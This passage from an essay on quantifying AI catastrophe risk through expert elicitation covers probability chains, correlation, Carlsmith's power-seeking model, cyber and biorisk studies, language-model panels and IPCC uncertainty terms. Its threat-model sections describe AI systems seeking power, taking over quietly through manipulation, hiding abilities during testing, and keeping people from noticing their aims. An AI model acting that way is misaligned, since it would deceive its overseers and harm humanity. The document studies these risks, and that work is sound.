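But both routes begin with the same escape, which has a probability of 0.5, and each then has a 0.25 chance of succeeding. The analyst should count the escape once:

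$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.75^2) = 21.9\%$$

The difference is small here but grows as routes share more links. Tammet and colleagues show that combining the final probabilities in pairs loses information when there are three or more routes, so the analyst needs a record of which links each route uses.

The panels also have to agree on what they are estimating. If each panel estimates the chance that its route is the one that ends humanity, the analyst can add the estimates, because only one route can do so. The formula above is for panels that estimate the chance that their route would end humanity if nothing else had done so first.

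### Carrying uncertainty through by random sampling

A single result hides how unsure the experts are. The usual remedy is Monte Carlo simulation, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists among the tools for AI risk. A computer draws a value for each link from the experts' answers, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If it draws the three links separately in the example, it gets these results:

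| Values drawn | Product | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Three high | 72.9% | 12.5% |
| Two high, one low | 8.1% | 37.5% |
| One high, two low | 0.9% | 37.5% |
| Three low | 0.1% | 12.5% |

The average is 12.5% again, though half of the samples are below 1%. If the computer instead draws one expert per sample and uses all three of that expert's answers, half of the samples are 72.9%, half are 0.1%, and the average is 36.5%. Drawing the links separately therefore assumes that an expert who is right about one link is no more likely to be right about another.

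Nuclear engineers call this problem state-of-knowledge correlation. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, tell analysts to consider it in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) of reactors. Suppose a plant has two identical valves, and the chance that a valve of this type fails is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal probability. Drawing a separate value for each valve gives an average chance of 0.01% that both fail. But whichever value is right applies to both valves, so the correct average is 0.018%.

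### What separate panels hide

When the same ten people judge every link, the analyst can see who gave high estimates for all of them. With a separate panel for each link, the analyst has only three lists, each with five high and five low answers, and cannot tell whether the epidemiologists who gave high estimates would also have given high ones for the security researchers' link. Depending on how the analyst matches people across the lists, the average of the products can be anywhere from 4.5% to 36.5%. People who gave high estimates for AI in the persuasion tournament also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, so the right figure is probably above 12.5%, the product of the panels' averages.

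The simplest way to find out is to have some people answer the questions for every link. The analyst multiplies each person's answers together, averages these products, and compares that average with the product of the average answers. In the example, the first figure is 2.9 times the second. The analyst could multiply the specialists' result by this ratio as a rough correction. Most of these people would be outside their field on most links, so their answers should be used only for the correction.

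The organisers could also ask each panel about the dependence directly. An interviewer might ask the epidemiologists, "If the worried half of the security panel is right, how likely is the worried half of your panel to be right too?" If every panel answered 50% about the panel before it, the result would stay at 12.5%. Answers of 75% would raise it to 22.5%, and answers of 100% to 36.5%. But even experts who are good at giving percentiles may find such questions hard.

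A more natural approach is to give all the panels the same two or three scenarios, such as fast and slow progress in AI, and have each panel answer once per scenario. The analyst multiplies the panels' probabilities within each scenario, then averages the results, weighting each by how likely that scenario is. This accounts only for the causes of dependence included in the scenarios, but it relies on the kind of judgment panellists are already making.

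### Two models of AI catastrophe

The two best-known attempts to do this for AI both use the six steps in a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The steps are that (1) people can build AI systems that plan and act strategically by 2070, (2) people have strong incentives to do so, (3) safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, (4) some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage, (5) these systems disempower nearly all of humanity, and (6) this is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps to get about 5%, and later raised the estimate to about 10%.

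In 2022 a health economist adapted these steps for an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a foundation that offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. The fund's own estimate was 15%, assuming that advanced AI arrives. The economist surveyed 42 readers of online forums that often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least partly expert, and then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts by drawing each step's answer from a random respondent. The geometric mean of these forecasts was 1.6%. About half were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher, so the economist concluded that we more likely than not live in a low-risk world.

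The essay and the discussion below it contain enough figures to compare five ways of combining the same answers:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Pool each step by the geometric mean of the odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then average | 17.3% |
| Average each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |
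| Mix different people's answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |

Readers criticised the essay for sampling each step independently, since someone who is pessimistic about one step is probably pessimistic about others. The criticism was fair, because treating the steps as unrelated lowers the average from 17.3% to 9.7%. The economist replied that the correlations in the survey were modest and that an error of this size matters little when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. The choice of average matters much more, since replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean lowers the 17.3% to 2.3%. The essay's low headline figure therefore comes mostly from the choice of average, which the economist admitted was debatable.

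The method came from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected alien civilisations when the galaxy should contain many. If the galaxy is equally likely to contain ten billion civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but finding none would be unsurprising. That reasoning works because the question is how likely the number is to be zero. In the AI case, the uncertain quantity is itself a probability, so an even chance of a 72.9% risk or a 0.1% risk amounts to a 36.5% risk.

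In 2023, a team of risk modellers built an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain. They used estimates from the experts who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, whose median for the final catastrophe was about 9%. For each step, the team fitted a curve to the spread of the reviewers' answers and sampled from it. By this model, about one expert in ten would put the final probability above 17%. Users can enter their own numbers, choose which reviewers to trust, and include broader arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. However, they have no test to guide them in choosing how much weight to give those arguments.

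The team then started from Carlsmith's 5% and made every step more uncertain. The median fell to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moved. For two steps $x$ and $y$, the reason is

$$E[xy] = E[x]\,E[y] + \text{cov}(x,y)$$

where $E$ is the average and the covariance, cov, measures how far the two estimates rise and fall together. If the covariance is zero, extra uncertainty leaves the average product unchanged. The team concluded that the apparent fall in risk was an illusion. Describing the future as six things that must go right for humanity to survive, instead of six that must go wrong, would make extra uncertainty appear to raise the risk.

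Their own model also treats the steps as independent, though they admit the covariances are probably not zero. In the three-link example, the covariance between the first two links is 0.16, which raises their joint probability from 0.25 to 0.41. If Carlsmith's reviewers also tended to give either high estimates at every step or low ones at every step, the model's average is too low.

### Whether long chains push estimates down

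Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that AI is likely to kill everyone, thinks people should avoid estimating probabilities by multiplying the chances of successive stages. His main example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

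Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People do not update enough on the earlier stages, for example by using 0.5 instead of 0.82 and 0.89 in the three-link example. They also treat stages as necessary when the outcome can happen without them. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a fight at the party convention. Carlsmith's chain has a similar weakness, because an AI system could take over quietly, by manipulation and economic pressure, without first doing $1 trillion of damage. Finally, people avoid extreme probabilities. If six links are each 99% likely, the whole chain is 94% likely, but a cautious panel that writes 90% for each will get 53%.

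There is little evidence that multiplying conditional probabilities regularly gives too low an answer. One surprising nomination doesn't show much, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that each probability had been conditional on the earlier ones, and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. In the 2022 survey, people's direct estimates of catastrophe roughly matched the product of their own six answers, so multiplying the answers didn't noticeably lower the result.

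People who judge a whole chain at once tend to overestimate the chance that every step happens. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote in 1974 that they start from the probability of a single step and do not adjust far enough. So if multiplying the steps gives a lower number than a direct guess, the guess may be too high. The multiplied estimate can also be too high if panelists avoid extreme probabilities. Three steps with a true probability of 1% each give one in a million, but a panel that writes 10% for each gets one in a thousand.

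Adding steps tends to lower a probability estimate, while listing alternatives tends to raise it. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people give an event a higher probability when its description lists separate cases. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same. Similarly, listing the ways an event could fail to happen makes the event seem less likely. However, Redden and Frederick's *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011) found in six studies that describing an event in more detail can also make it seem less likely, especially when the details were already easy to think of.

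When organisers split one route to AI catastrophe into many likely steps that must all happen, the main danger is underestimation. Overestimation is more likely when they list many unlikely routes, any one of which would be enough, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Twenty independent routes with a true probability of 0.1% each have a combined probability of about 2%, but if a panel rounds each of them up to 1%, the combined figure becomes about 18%. Panels that list routes and then divide each into steps risk both errors, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

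Organisers can measure the effect on their own panel. They could randomly give half the members a route split into three links and the other half the same route split into six, and ask everyone for a direct estimate as well. If the six-link version gives a much lower result, they should publish both results instead of choosing the one that looks more rigorous.

### Belief and Plausibility

All these methods produce a probability, which does not show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes also reporting two other numbers, belief and plausibility. Both come from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

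Imagine you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. Your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. Its Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

Each expert divides 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), certainty that it will not ($N$) and ignorance ($I$). Belief is $C$ and Plausibility is $C + I$. Lohn calculates the probability as $C/(C+N)$. A probability of 25% could therefore mean 25% certainty of catastrophe and 75% certainty of safety, or 0.1% certainty of catastrophe, 0.3% certainty of safety and 99.6% ignorance, which are very different messages to give a government. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could have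 had the same Belief in catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know.

Lohn's main example has two experts who give catastrophe 15% and 20%. If neither admits any ignorance, the rest of their certainty goes to safety. The analyst multiplies each pair of answers:

| | Expert B: catastrophe (0.20) | Expert B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 | 0.12 |
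| Expert A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The experts agree on catastrophe for 0.03 of the total probability mass, agree on safety for 0.68, and conflict on the other 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32.

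Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's estimate, because it treats the two estimates as independent evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if both experts started from even odds and separately found evidence of safety. But if both started at 1% and each found independent evidence that raised their estimate, the combined probability would be 81%, by the formula that Tammet and colleagues give for a shared starting point. The 4.2% therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the experts started from even odds. That is a strange starting point for human extinction, and few readers would notice the assumption.

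Yager's range is also hard to interpret. If both experts had said 15%, Yager's rule would still give a conflict of 0.255, because it treats a probability of 15% as two contradictory pieces of evidence. Much of the width of the range, from 0.03 to 0.32, therefore does not come from disagreement between the experts.

The results change again if the experts admit ignorance:

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
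|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the 15% and 20% is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Dempster's and Yager's rules are for independent experts. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a relative of the geometric mean, when experts interpret the same evidence differently. This is more common in AI risk, where most experts have read the same papers.

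Lohn concedes that having several techniques with such varied results is "an important shortcoming", and that some cases lead to paradoxes. In the best-known paradox, from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it certain.

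Lohn also accepts that experts would still be trying to quantify something they cannot know, and that they might do it less accurately than with probabilities, which analysts have had more practice calibrating. But Lohn argues that thinking and communicating clearly about risk matters more than accuracy. Lohn wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. These two extra questions would take little time and could improve any panel.

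Calculating a final range from the answers is less promising. If organisers treated 0.1 and 0.9 as the Belief and Plausibility of each link in the three-link example, and assumed the links were independent, the whole chain would have a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.729, a range so wide that a regulator could use it to justify almost any policy.

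## Structured elicitation already done for AI risks

Several groups have used structured elicitation to estimate some of the steps that could lead from AI to catastrophe. Most studied crime or terrorism that AI makes easier, because experts can base those estimates on past attacks. They have much less evidence for estimating the probability of human extinction.

### Turning a cyberattack into numbers

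The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of attack.

The team defines each scenario by who attacks, whom they attack and what kind of attack they use. In the methodology paper's example, this gives 560 possible combinations. The team dropped the unrealistic ones, favoured those that had been common in the past, and ended up with nine. For each scenario they estimate the number of groups that try it ($N$), the attempts each group makes in a year ($A$), the chance that an attempt succeeds ($P$) and the damage from a success ($H$). The expected damage per year is

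$$D = N \times A \times P \times H$$

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by half, the expected damage would be about $101 million a year. So AI can make a crime five times as costly without dramatically changing any part of it.

The team breaks the chance of a successful attack into a chain of steps. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, and keep only those whose failure would stop the attack. They then use incident reports and statistics to estimate every number for a world without useful AI, and a cybersecurity expert reviews the results. To test the review, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected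 to all three. Any AI panel could easily run the same test, preferably with more than one reviewer.

Few statistics exist on how much AI helps attackers, so the team uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI systems. An expert reads one task, assumes it is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve, and estimates how likely attackers with that system are to complete a particular step. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve. When a company releases a new model, analysts can use its test results to read a new estimate off the curve without calling the panel back.

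This is the most useful part of the design, because AI improves faster than panels can meet. But the curve's accuracy depends on how well the experts judge what a test result means in the real world.

The experts answer in the format of the IDEA protocol. Analysts fit a distribution to each answer and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. Each sample takes all its values from one expert, so a pessimist's high answers are not mixed with other experts' lower ones.

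Some of the models' simplifications would be a problem in a study of extinction. The models give no probability to success by a path that nobody listed. They also describe uncertainty about average outcomes, so Murray and colleagues expect them to understate the risk when rare, enormous losses matter most, and recommend modelling those losses separately. Extinction is the most extreme loss of this kind. All the models also assume that the benchmark results are accurate, so if AI systems hid their abilities during testing, every estimate would be too low.

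### A trial run on one step

Before building the full models, some of the same researchers tried the method on one step of an attack on a large company. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malicious software. They told the experts that the chance was 25% without AI, a figure supplied by professional forecasters. The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve nearly all the tasks in the study's benchmark.

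These figures come from only five complete sets of answers. The organisers invited twenty experts and eleven accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left after an hour. Two of the seven who finished had misunderstood the question, so the organisers excluded their answers. The workshop lasted two hours, with fifteen minutes for each task, including five for discussion.

The organisers split the experts into two groups that saw the same material. On the harder tasks, Group A's estimates were much higher than Group B's. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI system that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real operations are messier than puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use such a system well.

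In the published answers, one expert gave 75% for the easiest task before the discussion and 30% after it. The others had all written between 25% and 35%, so the first answer was probably a misunderstanding. On a harder task, a member of Group A moved from 40% to 55% after seeing that the other two remaining members had written 55% and 60%. That member could have been persuaded or could have deferred to the others. With groups this small, the gap between the groups may depend largely on which argument somebody happened to make first.

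A key point of disagreement was whether success at isolated puzzles predicts much about real attacks. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more such puzzles won't help. They recommend experiments that directly measure how much better people perform a realistic task with AI than without it.

### Nine models but only one human panel

For the full study, the organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts judged only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. That scenario has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to provide up to 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion led by superforecasters. This took up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert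 checked its answers for plausibility.

According to these models, the AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The apparent decrease in the other two is probably partly an artefact. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. This removed some very high values and lowered the average. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

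Human and simulated experts both judged the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. These three estimates are multiplied together, so if all three were 70% lower, the expected damage would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of the human figure. In practice, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times as high as the simulated one. If the humans were right, the results for the other eight scenarios could be far too low.

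The human figures are not very solid either. Their average was higher than at least three-quarters of the samples, so it depends heavily on a minority of very high values. One expert gave an estimate one-third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. The analysts also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they arguably should if everyone has the same information. The correlation between disagreement and range width was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another. The researchers point out that this measures consistency with the group, not calibration. They trained the experts with simple calibration exercises but didn't weight them by calibration scores.

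### Biosecurity experts and superforecasters on epidemics

A larger study asked about an outcome closer to mass death. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any assumption about AI and then under several:

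| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of customers and orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The institute says the superforecasters' results were similar, but its summary gives figures only for the experts. Those figures imply that the safeguards would remove about 90% of the added risk.

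The median answer is slightly lower for half of all non-experts being able to make a virus than for an AI system doing well on a test, even though the first sounds much more dangerous. The difference is small and may be noise, or experts may have taken the test result as a sign that AI was improving quickly at everything.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The 0.3% estimate is therefore out of date, and by the experts' conditional answers the risk should now be about 1.5%. Conditional questions let readers make this correction themselves. But someone who gives 1.5% while imagining a surprising future might give a different number once that future has arrived and nothing terrible has happened.

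*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk of an epidemic in a narrower case, in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave similar median estimates. This is mild support at best, because people who have just read an estimate tend to stay close to it.

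*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a later randomised trial that directly tested one link in this chain. Beginners attempted laboratory tasks, some with help from AI and some with only the internet. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but the interval includes both no benefit and a doubling. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, and later ones may well be more useful.

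The Forecasting Research Institute had asked people to predict the result. Its follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, reports that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. This is some evidence against assigning each link to the relevant discipline. However, the question was how much a chatbot helps beginners, which isn't really about viruses, and a single trial is weak evidence about who forecasts better.

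After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of an epidemic, and the estimates moved closer together. They had also seen each other's forecasts, so conformity may explain some of these changes. They also said that if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful, the chance of an epidemic would only double. They evidently thought laboratory skill is just one of several obstacles.

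An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is still very far from extinction. About 80,000 times as many people are alive today.

### RAND's study of extinction

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) at RAND examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate damage to the climate. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, they started from the hypothesis that there is no describable scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample, drawing on what specialists know about each of the three.

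The researchers found that extinction would be very hard to bring about. Using the world's nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors somewhere, even after the fallout and any cooling that followed. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, some of whom could probably rebuild. Certain industrial gases warm the planet thousands of times as strongly as carbon dioxide, so enough of them might make the Earth uninhabitable, but someone would have to produce huge quantities without being stopped. The researchers could not show that AI would definitely create an extinction threat in any of the three cases, but they could not rule it out.

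They also wrote that an AI system would need to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, get people to help or at least keep them from noticing, and survive without humans to maintain its power and machinery. With little change, these requirements could serve as the steps whose probabilities experts estimate in an elicitation.

The study gives no overall probability because its method tests whether something is possible, not how likely it is. Physics and biology can help establish whether a gas could overheat the planet, but they offer very little evidence about whether an AI system would want to make it. Omitting the number was reasonable because any estimate would have depended mostly on the question where the team had the least evidence. The study is most useful for the severity factor in Baum's formula. It suggests that people who treat "AI causes a terrible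 disaster" as nearly the same as "everyone dies" are overestimating that factor, although this applies to a single disaster and not to a system that deliberately hunted down survivors.

### Language models as panellists

Human panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers want to replace them with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave one model five expert roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer. The simulated experts went through ordinary Delphi rounds, with another copy of the model as facilitator.

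Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on a task with known answers. They hid the benchmark score of one AI system and asked the simulated panel to estimate it from the scores of the others. With the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for the mean of the other scores. Most of this accuracy disappeared when they removed the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, so the panels were using knowledge about them. However, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

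They then repeated three studies that had used human experts:

| Human study | How close the simulated panels came |
|---|---|
| The trial run on malicious software | GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5 percentage points on average, and Opus 4.1 by 13. The two human groups differed by 17. |
| The ransomware scenario | Close on probabilities, but further apart on the numbers of attackers and attempts |
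| Sea-level rise from melting ice sheets | With strong warming, about half the human median for 2050. By 2300 the two models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. |

Experts agreed most where they had a known baseline and least where they had to extrapolate. This suggests they would agree even less about extinction, which requires more extrapolation than any of these. Fritz is also an author of the ransomware study, so a comparison by an unconnected team would be useful.

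The greater danger is that all the simulated experts make the same mistake. In the ransomware study, different roles within the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after feedback. The same role in two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. So a panel of five simulated experts is fairly close to one expert answering five times. If the underlying model has learned a common error about epidemics, all five will repeat it, and their near-perfect agreement will look like strong evidence. Lorenz and Fritz accept that the final spread is a poor guide to uncertainty, and recommend looking at the first round and at differences between models.

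Using several language models helps, but they were trained on much of the same text, and so on the views of the same experts. Human panellists have also read some of the same material, but at least some of them have practical experience too, such as treating patients or defending a network.

Simulated panels seem most useful for testing questions before human experts answer them. In the ransomware study, the briefing said that 30% of victims pay, with payments of about $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but most of the simulated experts started by multiplying the two figures. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimate came within 6% of the human median. Lorenz and Fritz found this ambiguity because the simulated and human answers differed. Similar problems could remain undetected in questions where the answers agreed.

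### AI forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes regular AI forecasts of catastrophe itself, using the median of four leading models from different families. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares them with the human experts on LEAP, who answered a similar question a few months earlier:

| AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity | AI models, September 2026 | Median expert, May to June 2026 |
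|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so the choice of models matters here too. The models search the web before answering and could easily find the human forecasts, so the two columns aren't fully independent.

The Forecasting Research Institute argues that these forecasts can be trusted because an AI model reached parity with superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, in July 2026. The claim of parity is disputed, and the institute's own project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), says only that the best models "approach superforecaster accuracy". The dispute matters less for forecasts of extinction, because even superforecasters' record on short-term questions is a poor guide to their accuracy on extinction.

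### How much evidence each study had

The studies differ greatly in how much their numbers rest on evidence about the link in question:

| Study | What people judged | Evidence about the link | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run on malicious software | One step of an attack | Descriptions of five test tasks | Whether test tasks resemble real attacks |
| Nine cyberattack models | Every step from attackers to financial loss | Incident data for the world without AI, test tasks for AI's effect | Human experts judged only one scenario |
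| Epidemic study | The chance of an epidemic, given what AI can do | Virology tests, and later a randomised trial | The steps between laboratory skill and an epidemic |
| RAND's extinction study | Whether three methods could kill everyone | Research on weapons, disease and climate | Whether an AI system would try |

The randomised trial is the best evidence for any single link, because it measured what people could do with AI instead of asking experts to imagine it. The cyberattack models cover a whole chain, and analysts could eventually check their predictions because companies and police forces record some of the losses. None of the studies had comparable evidence about what goals an advanced AI system would have, and no one has yet found a way to test this in a laboratory.

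### Whether anyone has done the full study

No one appears to have published a calibrated, multidisciplinary, link-by-link elicitation of the probability of human extinction from AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a review from December 2025, found that published risk scenarios usually cover one field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and rarely follow the whole chain from a dangerous ability to the final harm. It also named calibrated expert judgment as a priority for future work. The review is a year old, so a newer study could exist, but none of the 2026 work described here is an elicitation of this kind.

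Several projects have some of the parts that a structured multidisciplinary elicitation needs. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report judged a complete chain of steps ending in existential catastrophe, but each reviewer judged every step, and nobody tested their calibration. The Delphi study with 272 experts covered many risks, but the worst outcome it considered was far less severe than extinction. The epidemic study included both biologists and superforecasters but covered only one kind of disaster.

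One likely reason for the gap is that structured elicitation can take many experts and a lot of time. Lorenz and Fritz note that an ordinary three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and that a US risk assessment of five nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. An extinction study would need panels from at least four fields.

AI is also getting harder to separate from the other routes to disaster. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much of the total risk of global catastrophe comes from AI, the median expert said about 30% if AI progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. Some experts who gave high answers argued that AI is becoming part of every route, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If they are right, the organisers of a full study would have to decide how much AI must contribute to a war or an epidemic before it counts as an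 AI catastrophe, and this choice could change the final probability a great deal.

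## Scientific assessment bodies modelled on the IPCC

If somebody carried out the full study, governments would still have to decide whether to believe it. They would receive it alongside surveys, tournaments and AI-written forecasts that disagree widely. On climate change, governments rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review the published science and state how sure it is of each finding. Two bodies now do something similar for AI, but neither has published a probability of catastrophe.

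### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. It assesses published research on climate change, its effects and possible responses. It does no research of its own and does not tell governments which policies to choose. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts and ways to cut emissions, and each writes a long report every six to eight years.

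Governments and observer organisations nominate IPCC authors. Scientists elected by the governments then choose among the nominees, looking for expertise and a balance of regions, of men and women, and of newcomers and veterans. The physical-science part of the Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021, had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 papers.

The drafts go through three rounds of review. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the final draft of the summary for policymakers. Authors must answer every comment, and review editors check that they do. The 2021 report drew 78,007 comments. Review still missed a serious error in a 2007 IPCC report, which stated that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The embarrassment helped bring about an outside review of the IPCC's procedures in 2010.

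Finally, government delegates meet the authors for a week or two and go through the summary line by line until nobody objects to any sentence. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which the delegates accept as a whole without editing. Governments can therefore influence what the summary says and how bluntly it says it, but they are not supposed to change the findings.

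### Confidence, likelihood and when to give a number

The IPCC's three working groups used to express uncertainty differently. According to *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (IPCC, 2010), the physical scientists mostly gave likelihoods, while the impacts group mixed likelihoods with levels of confidence. The emissions group used neither and described the evidence in words. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave all three a common system.

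Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they judge their confidence, on a scale of five levels from very low to very high. Confidence is a verdict on the quality of the support for a finding, and readers should not treat it as a probability. If the authors also have a probability, they can give it as a number or use one of these terms:

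| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

Authors are not allowed to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that nobody knows. Lohn's Belief and Plausibility use numbers to make the same distinction between a middling probability and a lack of knowledge.

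How precise the authors may be depends on how much they know:

| What the authors can determine | What they may state |
|---|---|
| Very little, because the quantity is ambiguous or poorly understood | Evidence and agreement only |
| Its direction or its order of magnitude | A confidence level, if possible |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise a confidence level |
| The probability of an event | That probability, if confidence is high or very high |
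| A whole distribution, for example from a formal survey of experts | Its percentiles, if confidence is high or very high |

Under these rules, a report on human extinction from AI could not give a probability, because the evidence is limited and agreement is low. It would have to state this and explain what the outcome depends on. It might be able to assess single links in the causal chain more fully. For example, a randomised trial has tested how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory, so there is at least some evidence to rate for that link. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend judging causes and effects separately, because people can be very sure what would follow from an event but very unsure whether it will happen.

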